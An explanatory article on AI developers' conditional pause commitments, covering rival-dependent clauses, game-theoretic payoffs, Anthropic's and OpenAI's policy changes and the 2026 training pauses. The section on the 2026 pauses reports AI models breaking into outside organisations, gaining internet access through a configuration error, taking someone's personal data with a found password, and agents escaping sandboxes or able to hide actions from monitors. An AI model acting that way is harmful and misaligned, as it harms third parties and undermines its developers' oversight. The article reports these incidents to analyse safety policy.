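# Conditional AI pause commitments: promises that depend on rivals, and how their triggers are verified

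## What it means to make a pause depend on rivals

A conditional AI pause commitment is an AI company's promise to hold back some dangerous work if a stated condition is met. The companies making these promises are mostly frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A pause temporarily stops a named activity, which may be training a new model, using it inside the company, or releasing it to customers. A company can pause one of these and continue the others.

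The first conditional pause commitments, made in 2023, depended on the company's own model. Some newer ones depend on what competitors do. A developer may say that it will pause if its rivals do, only while it is ahead of them, or only until one of them becomes careless. A rival-conditional commitment is a promise of restraint whose force depends on what other developers do, and its trigger is the fact that switches it on or off.

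### If-then commitments and rival-conditional ones

The older kind of promise is an if-then commitment, which the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains in detail. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or further development until it does. The paper's worked example is a model that could advise a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Suppose the advice would give this person, say, a better than 10 percent chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then release the model only where determined users would reliably fail to extract that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot store the model that securely should not keep it. A capability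 threshold is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards in this way.

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this type. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, and 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

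The trigger in the weapons example depends only on the developer's own model, which the developer can test whenever it likes. Even this has proved hard. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it reported that some models had clearly approached its thresholds, but its staff could not tell whether they had passed them. A trigger that depends on a rival is harder to verify because the rival holds the evidence and has commercial reasons to keep it secret.

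Unlike a model's capabilities, rivals' behavior can change in response to a developer's promise. A good part of the case for rival-conditional commitments rests on the hope that it will.

The two kinds of commitment are harder to tell apart in practice than on paper, because a policy that doesn't mention rivals may still have an unspoken exception for them. In a forum discussion titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant thought it would be "kinda weird" to read the Carnegie primer's wording on delay as no longer applying whenever other groups did not delay. The participant then quoted a later passage in the primer about irresponsible actors rushing ahead, which goes on to recommend an escape clause.

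### Four kinds of clause

A relaxation clause lets a developer lower its safeguards when a rival goes ahead without comparable ones. For example, a developer might write, "We may drop this safeguard if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without it."

A lead clause binds a developer only while the developer is clearly ahead of its rivals. For example, a developer might promise, "As long as nobody else is close, we will train no further until we can show that it is safe."

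A matching clause requires a developer to match its rivals' safety measures once those are shown to be strong. For example, a developer might promise, "If every rival at our level proves that its safeguards are strong, we will hold our model back until ours are as good."

In a joint pause, each participant stops only if the others verifiably do the same. For example, a developer might promise, "We will stop training if every other leading developer stops and lets us check."

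Anthropic's current policy has both a lead clause and a matching clause. In June 2026, the company said it would expect to join a verified joint pause.

A commitment's default rule is what it requires when evidence about rivals is missing or unclear. A developer that knows nothing about its rivals stays bound under a relaxation clause, since nothing has happened to release it, but stays free under a matching clause or a joint pause. Under a lead clause, the result depends on the wording. The developer is free if the pause applies only when there is clear evidence that no rival is close, and bound if the pause lifts only when there is clear evidence that one is. Since developers seldom know much about each other's unreleased work, the default rule may determine their obligations more often than the trigger does.

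### The six parts of a clause

Each of these clauses has the same six parts. The Carnegie primer's escape clause, a short example, would let a developer stop keeping its commitments if someone who does not keep them is close to building more capable models.

| Part | What it has to settle | In the Carnegie escape clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Which company or companies | The developer that adopts it |
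| Trigger | Which fact switches the restraint on or off | A developer outside the commitments is close to building a more capable model |
| Evidence required | How sure one must be, and from what sources | No standard |
| Activity restrained | Training, internal use, release, or several of these | Everything the commitments cover, which lapses together |
| What ends the restraint | When the developer may resume, or must stop again | The trigger ends it; no rule for restoring it |
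| Who decides | The person or body that judges whether the trigger has been met | Nobody named, so in effect the developer |

The primer offers the wording as a sketch and points to fuller language from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its gaps are therefore understandable, but they matter. "Close to building" could mean a month or a year, and the sketch doesn't specify whether the old safeguards return if the careless rival later goes bankrupt.

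Anthropic has named three of the six parts as essential to a joint pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company's view that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", meaning who decides whether a trigger has been met. The standard of evidence belongs with these three, because without one the adjudicator can rely only on discretion.

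### Why a developer would look at its rivals at all

The argument against a company pausing alone, even if it thinks its next model is dangerous, is that the danger comes from all developers together. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, describes this as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Felstead quotes Anthropic as saying that a lone pause would mainly change who the front-runner is.

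*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the standard account of the problem for AI companies. In a collective action problem, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party believes that defecting is in its own interest. In a prisoner's dilemma that belief is true whatever the others do, while in an assurance game it is true only if the others are likely to defect too.

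Two tables show the difference. In each, two developers, A and B, choose whether to pause training or continue. The first number in a cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters except where a calculation uses them.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

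Suppose rivals A and B each choose whether to pause. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does. B has the same payoffs, so both continue and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing. Better information does not help, because even if A knew for certain that B had paused, it would still do better by continuing.

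Suppose A makes a binding promise to pause if and only if B pauses. B can then no longer continue while A pauses. B gets 3 if both pause and 1 if both continue, so it pauses, and A also gets 3. The promise has to be binding because, once B has paused, A would get 4 by continuing and only 3 by pausing. A must also be able to observe whether B has paused, or it cannot keep its promise. Finally, one developer has to move first. If both make the same promise and wait for each other, they keep their promises whether both pause or both continue.

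With these numbers, A's checking can be far from perfect and still give B a reason to be honest. Suppose B says it has paused but secretly keeps training. With probability *q*, A catches it and continues training too, which leaves B with 1; otherwise B gets 4. Cheating is then worth 4 − 3*q* on average. If B does pause, it gets 3, unless A raises a false alarm, with probability *f*, and resumes training, which leaves B with 0. Honesty is then worth 3 − 3*f* on average. B does better by being honest when *q* − *f* is greater than one third, so a rise in the chance of a false alarm weakens B's incentive as much as an equal fall in the chance of catching cheating.

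The assurance game changes the order of two outcomes:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A prefers a joint pause to racing ahead alone, perhaps because it fears that its own unrestrained model would be a disaster for everyone, itself included. It still does not want to be the only one to stop. What it should do depends on how likely it thinks B is to pause. Call that probability *p*:

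- Pausing is worth 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*.
- Continuing is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*.
- Pausing is better when 4*p* > 1 + 2*p*, that is, when *p* > ½.

If developer A thinks developer B is more than 50 percent likely to pause, A should pause too, without being forced. Below 50 percent, A should continue, so two developers who would both rather stop can end up racing only because each doubts the other will pause.

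Askell and colleagues list five factors that favour cooperation. In this calculation, trust raises *p* and the other four change the payoffs. The threshold drops from a half to a third if the payoff for a joint pause rises from 4 to 5, the payoff for continuing alone falls from 3 to 2, the payoff for pausing alone rises from 0 to 0.5, or each side's payoff when both race falls from 1 to 0.5. A company that wants its rivals to pause can therefore work on these payoffs as well as its reputation for honesty.

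Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma requires enforcement that penalizes or prevents breaking the promise, and that enforcement depends on information. In an assurance game, cooperation mainly requires information, which can be gathered without enforcement.

### Which game the developers are playing

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked Washington to back an international framework able to slow AI development. Signatories acknowledged that no company could slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, since everyone may be safer slowing together while anyone who slows alone risks defeat. Both statements are equally true of an assurance game. The two games differ in whether a developer would stop if it knew that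 its rivals had really stopped. The petition is weak evidence of this, because a company that would cheat has every reason to say that it would not.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states racing to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) face an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the racers' own premise that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. They reason that such a powerful technology could provoke an attack by the losing side, escape its makers' control, or concentrate power enough to end democracy at home. A well-informed state would therefore prefer mutual restraint and race only if it expected others to, which makes verification the remedy. The argument follows from its premises, but it covers only states that see all of these dangers. A company that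 expects to keep control of its models and earn a great deal from them may well see its situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

A developer may not prefer a joint pause to a joint race. In the payoffs of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn only 1 each. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock: both sides prefer the race, so an offer to pause together tempts neither. Over the whole game, however, unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe end with 59 each on average, while two who are always unsafe average 68 each multiplied by the probability of escaping ruin. The joint race therefore stops being the better deal once the risk of ruin passes about 13 percent. The experimenters chose these numbers, which are not estimates about real companies,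 but they show how much of the disagreement over pausing could come down to different guesses about one probability.

The cells also cover only the two players. Askell and colleagues point out that companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm to people who never buy their products. A race that suits both developers can be very bad for the public, and no promise between the developers will fix that.

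### The positions and where they part

Some argue that a developer should stop dangerous work whatever its rivals do. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares slowing down to driving a little less fast through fog near the Grand Canyon. Defenders of relaxation clauses want safeguards to hold until a less careful rival threatens to take the lead, because they think restraint after that point would let the least careful developer lead. Under its current policy, Anthropic firmly promises to delay only where it is clearly ahead or its rivals have shown that they are careful too. Felstead thinks that a pause must be collective and verifiable among the frontier companies to be effective. Others want the limits set by law, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model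 may help to improve later ones, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports. Opponents of any pause object that it would forgo great benefits or let authoritarian states develop advanced AI first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also opposes a pause. He favours slowing down but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

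Part of this disagreement is about the payoffs, especially how dangerous the next models are and whether a lone pause achieves anything. The rest is about three practical questions. The first is whether anyone can write a trigger such as "clearly ahead" or "strong safety measures" so that two honest people would apply it in the same way. The second is whether outsiders can check what a rival is doing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hopes to do this with embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside each company. The third is whether competitors may legally agree to hold back their products at all. Felstead warns that an American court might treat a joint pause as an illegal agreement to restrict output, however good the reasons for it.

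## Stopping whatever rivals do: the case for it and what happened in practice

A developer can promise to stop regardless of what its rivals do. For example, it might promise, "If our next model reaches this level of danger before our safeguards are ready, we will stop training it, whatever anyone else does." This promise is unconditional only in that nothing a rival does can release the developer from it. It still has a trigger, and it doesn't commit the developer to stop permanently.

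### The case for an unconditional promise

Such a promise is fairly easy to apply because the developer needs to know only about its own model and safeguards. The promise needs no default rule for cases where the developer does not know what rivals are doing.

Outsiders can also judge an unconditional promise more easily. An assessor needs access only to the company that made the public promise, and that company has some reason to show that it is keeping it. Judging a lead clause takes evidence about every serious competitor, none of which has promised anything. If an assessor has a 90 percent chance of judging each of five competitors correctly, and the errors are independent, the chance of being right about all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

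A promise to stop whatever rivals do also removes an excuse for breaking it. A developer makes its promise while stopping is still hypothetical. By the time it has to stop, doing so would hurt its business, and it has a lot to gain from concluding that some rival is reckless or close behind. The evidence about rivals will often be unclear enough to support that conclusion, but under an unconditional promise it wouldn't justify continuing.

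Finally, a developer that stops may set an example, though how much this achieves depends on which game the developers are playing. In the assurance game, an unconditional promise by developer A to pause is enough to persuade developer B to pause too, if B believes it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same promise leaves A with nothing and rewards B for racing, so A would do better to make its pause depend on B's.

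Amodei believes that a good example can also change rivals' incentives, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. He thinks the effect is strongest when the leading company sets the example, but admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

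The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that races to lead by example draws its rivals into two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers Anthropic's safety practices far from adequate. His objection is serious for a company that stays ahead by building faster, but it has much less force against one that sets its example by stopping.

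### Anthropic's promise and its withdrawal

The main example of such a promise is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from its first version in September 2023 to version 2.2 in May 2025. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model that crossed a capability threshold, for example in biology, needed the next level of protection against misuse and theft of its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anthropic says it meant to require these safeguards for training new models as well as for launching them. It promised to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Apart from an exception for reckless rivals, that promise depended only on Anthropic's own models and progress on safeguards.

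Anthropic set detailed requirements for ASL-2 and ASL-3 but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet say what safeguards such capable models would need.

Up to ASL-3, the policy worked much as its advocates had hoped. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to develop better classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers, and to use them to block dangerous material. The company activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and found the burden reasonable. Other companies adopted similar frameworks, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind doing so within a few months of Anthropic's policy. This is evidence that developers copy each other, although a rival gives up far less by publishing a policy than by stopping work.

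The trigger turned out to be less clear than the case for unconditional promises assumes. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such trials end. In unclear cases Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. An outsider judging whether the company had to pause would have faced the same uncertainty with less information.

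On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and withdrew the general promise to pause. It gave three reasons:

- Its uncertainty about whether models had passed the thresholds made for a weak public case that other developers and governments should act.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, and governments had moved slowly.
- The company might find the safeguards at higher levels impossible to put in place alone.

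To illustrate the last point, Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights. Reaching RAND's top security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. A developer that promises to stop until it has safeguards no company can build alone has in effect promised to stop until governments help. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels in its own policy so that it could easily comply, but decided this would betray the policy's spirit. Instead, it rewrote the policy before its models reached those levels.

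Version 3.0 still lists safeguards that Anthropic plans to pursue regardless of what others do. It also lists more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic must publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. It must also report on its models' risks every three to six months, and independent experts must review some of these reports. Anthropic can meet these safeguard and disclosure duties without stopping development or deployment.

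The company's reasons show why the old promise would have been hard to keep, but they are weaker as evidence that circumstances had changed. By its own account, Anthropic had recognised in 2023 that it probably couldn't put the later safeguards in place alone, and had hoped that governments would be ready to help by then, but they were not. A long pause at that point would have been the policy working as written. Nobody knows whether it would have persuaded governments to act, because the company changed the policy before it had to pause.

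### The dispute over what the policy had promised

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie primer on if-then commitments and now works at Anthropic, defended the change on LessWrong, a forum popular with people worried about AI risk. He said he had always regarded the 2023 policy as a first version. Other large projects of his had changed almost beyond recognition, and he would have expected a completely new kind of risk policy to do the same. He also said that in his writing on if-then commitments he had treated them mainly as a route to regulation and had generally discussed escape clauses.

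Some critics on the forum remembered the policy very differently. One said Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that it tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses was tied so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. According to this critic, the employees presented the policy as an explicit commitment and never said it depended on other companies adopting something similar. The critic did not accuse Karnofsky himself of saying anything misleading.

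Another critic had expected revisions to adjust the safeguards as the company learned more, and did not think anyone would have predicted that the company would remove the if-then promise itself. This critic said people had made career decisions because of that promise. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in this, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what to whom.

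A defender of the policy argued that its text had stated clearly when Anthropic would pause, and that whether the text might later change was a separate matter. The first critic replied that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

Karnofsky's defence shows that the policy was open to revision, not that it depended on rivals. When the trigger is met, a developer with a revisable promise has to stop or else publish a new policy and take the criticism, whereas a promise that depends on rivals can let it continue under the existing policy. The critics therefore have the better case about what the old policy said, apart from the exception for reckless rivals.

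Their complaint about revision still applies to unconditional promises in general. If a company's leaders can rewrite the promise, it lasts only as long as they want to keep it. Anthropic withdrew its promise partly because of what governments and other developers had failed to do, although an unconditional promise is supposed to hold regardless of what others do.

One critic also challenged the reason about political climate, arguing that a leading developer helps create that climate and that Anthropic could have used its position to tell the public a pause was possible and desirable. In response to a related criticism, Karnofsky said that support for slowing AI had fallen well short of what he and others had hoped, and that this counted even more heavily against people who wanted an immediate pause.

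### The pauses of 2026

After Anthropic withdrew its promise, it and OpenAI stopped some of their work several times without waiting for anyone else. No earlier rule specifically required these stops, and each company decided when to begin them.

From February to June, Anthropic withheld its most powerful model, Mythos, from general release. The Next Web lists both the withholding and the release in its timeline of the company's year. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the sceptical blog Tech Trenches, reports Amodei's later estimate that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

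The stops during training began after a series of break-ins by AI systems. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its AI had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On July 30, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its own systems had broken into three organisations.

OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Axios reported on August 18 that the pause had lasted two weeks and covered training of the latest models for deployment. Its stated terms did not cover other kinds of training or products that customers already used. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

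Anthropic disclosed a similar step at the end of August. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's own post of August 31 describes a narrower pause. The company had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise, and halted cybersecurity tests run with outside parties, but the pause did not cover training in lower-risk environments.

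OpenAI's next pause was wider. On September 20, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. It has since ended that pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it "resumed reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" on October 1. Inference means running a finished model, and the phrase "internal inference" suggests that customers could keep using the models they already had.

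During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, which they could use to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. The company fixed these problems and tightened its network restrictions. It reported that no agent had found an easy route to the internet that would hide its activity from the company's monitors.

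Outside evidence on the repairs is mixed. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards in use, but that they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume, and announced on October 23 that it had resumed training about three weeks earlier.

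OpenAI also held back a finished model. On September 28, it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, and said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, as KTVU reports. OpenAI gave no end date for the pause in release, and it resumed training three days later. It also continued to produce other models. By November 19, the comparison figures Google supplied for its newest model included GPT-6.2 Sol, as Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol’a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ* shows.

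In the longest announced stop to training, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's paragraph on the decision in full. Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted better protection for its model weights and better alignment, meaning models that behave as their makers intend. He opposes a pause of AI development as a whole, though this decision pauses one part of it.

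In the meantime, Anthropic is still doing research and development on a smaller scale, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News. It has moved dozens of technical employees into safety and related work, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and is moving more than 100 others. It now requires its most sensitive models to be trained and run on a computing cluster that few people can enter, and it is reviewing its training data. If these improvements fall short in January, it will delay pretraining again.

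Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models while continuing to update its top Mythos and Fable models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company postponed the full internal use of one advanced model to test it further and improve monitoring.

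### Whether the delay is real

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, as Tech Trenches points out, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The blog compares the delay with the company's June pledge to pause if others did: "This one drops the rivals and keeps the exit." A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the "pause" was just a natural gap between two models, after Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose such a serious deception.

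Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing is better evidence than the essay. On October 26, before the essay appeared, Anthropic told investors in the filing that it had put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in the filing of delayed revenue and of falling behind competitors. Because a false statement in such a document carries legal risk, even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something in its schedule. The filing does not show whether the work would otherwise have begun in November. An embedded evaluator who had seen the earlier training plans could settle that, and Amodei says the company has begun working with such evaluators.

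### What stopping alone can achieve

A company that stops alone can still prevent some harm. OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations. In one test described in Anthropic's filing, an early model found a stored password and gained administrator access to another party's system, where it changed settings and obtained someone's personal data. Stopping such runs until the company has repaired its defences reduces the danger from them at once, whatever its rivals are doing. The September pause gave OpenAI time to find and fix real gaps in its defences.

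The argument against stopping alone concerns a different danger, that a less careful developer will be first to build an extremely powerful system. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley gives a rough example in which the chance of a good outcome is 80 percent if Anthropic gets there first and 60 percent if anyone else does. On those numbers, stopping permanently would be a bad bet for Anthropic.

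The conclusion is different for a short delay, using the same numbers. Suppose, to add an invented figure, that Anthropic has an even chance of getting there first. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 70 percent, halfway between 60 and 80.

- If Anthropic stops for good, the chance falls to 60 percent. Stopping is worthwhile only if its example raises the other developers' odds from 60 to more than 70 percent.
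- If a delay lowers Anthropic's chance of being first from 50 to 40 percent, the delay is worthwhile only if it raises Anthropic's own odds of a good outcome from 80 to more than 85 percent.
- If the delay lowers its chance of being first only to 48 percent, an improvement from 80 to 81 percent is enough.

A developer that rejects a permanent stop can still have good reason to wait a few weeks, even if no rival pauses. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how much of its lead the developer loses and how much safer it becomes in that time.

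Both quantities are uncertain. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is half of it. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, stopping all work for six weeks would lose about as much progress as stopping for twelve weeks would have in 2025. But Anthropic has delayed only pretraining, and a model can keep improving through reinforcement learning and other later stages.

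Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of Amodei's essay, but the rise is poor evidence about the cost of the delay. The filing had disclosed the delay a month earlier, and Tech Trenches notes that funds tracking a major share index had to buy the stock that day.

The company has also been careful not to promise that it will act the same way again. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the stock market filing as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators by itself but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. By his account, Anthropic also tells investors there that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Yet the same filing disclosed a delay that no rival had agreed to match. Anthropic is evidently willing to stop alone when it judges this worthwhile, but it keeps the right to decide otherwise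 next time.

One statement about stopping remains that does not mention rivals. Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The statement gives no threshold or standard of evidence, and it applies only if the people who would have to stop change their own minds.

### What rivals did

The release dates give little support to the hope that others will follow an example. Anthropic's dates here come from Tech Trenches. Google's come from its own announcement, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), and from The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, which counts Neon as the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks.

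| What stopped | When it applied | When the public learned of it | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning for deployment | Two weeks in the summer | August 18 | Anthropic also paused some training that summer |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in the summer | August 31 | OpenAI also paused some training that summer |
| Training and much internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | By September 25 | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22; Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon around October 1 |
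| Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | From September 28 | September 28 | Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9; Google brought out its Gemini 4 models |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | November to January 2027 at the earliest | October 26 | Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18 |

Google had its own reasons for caution. On September 18, it disclosed that Gemini had hacked into three companies in May during a test of its cybersecurity skills, KTVU reports. Google went on to release a series of Gemini 4 models, with Neon replacing Argon after less than two months.

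These releases show that Google kept selling new models when OpenAI or Anthropic stopped some of their work. They reveal much less about Google's training, because a model released in November finished most of its training earlier. A company that slowed its training in November might show no gap in its releases until well into 2027. Some of the pauses were also too short or too poorly publicised to test how rivals would respond. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September pause, before the public knew about the pause. Until October 23, a rival that had decided to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have had no announcement that OpenAI had resumed.

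The two summer pauses look more like one company following another, but each company had just discovered that its models had broken into other people's systems. That would explain both pauses even if neither company influenced the other.

OpenAI's delay may have indirectly influenced Anthropic's. RogerDearnaley points out that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to safety problems in the autumn, which would have made it easier for Anthropic to wait. He also thinks that Anthropic worries less than it did about Chinese developers catching up. If he is right, one company's stop can make the next company's easier even when nobody has promised anything. But he is guessing at Anthropic's motives from outside the company, and Anthropic's stated reasons for the delay are the security of its weights and the alignment of its models.

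## Relaxing safeguards when a rival has none

A relaxation clause can spare a developer the burden of safeguards that a careless rival does without. That burden can be large. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. Such a clause can also cut a pause short, because a developer waiting for its safeguards to meet some standard can then end the wait by lowering the standard as well as by improving the safeguards.

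### Anthropic's exception for reckless rivals

Anthropic's exception was narrow at first. GovAI quotes the 2023 wording, under which the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The example was a case where "a clearly bad actor" was building up its AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless the actor was stopped, and where AI would help with the defence.

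In October 2024 the company replaced this with a much broader footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its required safeguards if any other frontier developer passes a capability threshold, or is "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent safeguards, and that developer's actions seriously endanger the world. The reason given is that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In 2023, Anthropic's justification for going ahead had been to help stop the reckless developer.

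The May 2025 version kept the footnote but attached it to the rule on changing the policy, so Anthropic had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, get its own board's approval, and update the public policy before the change took effect. Anthropic also promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and to press the US government to act. It set no limit on how far it could lower its safeguards.

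### OpenAI's clause and its three conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, dated April 15, 2025, contains a stricter clause. It concerns systems with High capability, which significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, or Critical capability, which create a new kind of threat. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If another frontier developer builds or releases such a system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area of capability. It must first "rigorously confirm that such a scenario has occurred", so a forecast is not enough. It must also meet three conditions:

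- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support that claim.

*Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the new version, describes the trigger more narrowly than the framework itself does. The announcement refers to a rival that "releases a high-risk system", but under the framework, a system that the rival has built but not released can also count. Outsiders can test a released model themselves, but they would mostly have to take OpenAI's word about an unreleased one.

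The clause names no outside judge. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to require. The company's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

The clause may also affect pauses in development. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Since the clause covers rivals' Critical systems, OpenAI could arguably use it to lower that standard and resume sooner.

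In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On September 1 it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI appears not to have published a rewritten version by early December, so the April 2025 wording remains in place. In practice OpenAI has been tightening its safeguards. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes a safety review before a model may advance to each new stage, and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

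### Comparisons with rivals outside the clauses

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, has no relaxation clause of the old kind. The company has already withdrawn most of the promises that such a clause would relax. Comparisons with rivals now belong in its regular risk reports. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because it adds little to that risk, it must explain the following:

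- what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation

If the argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

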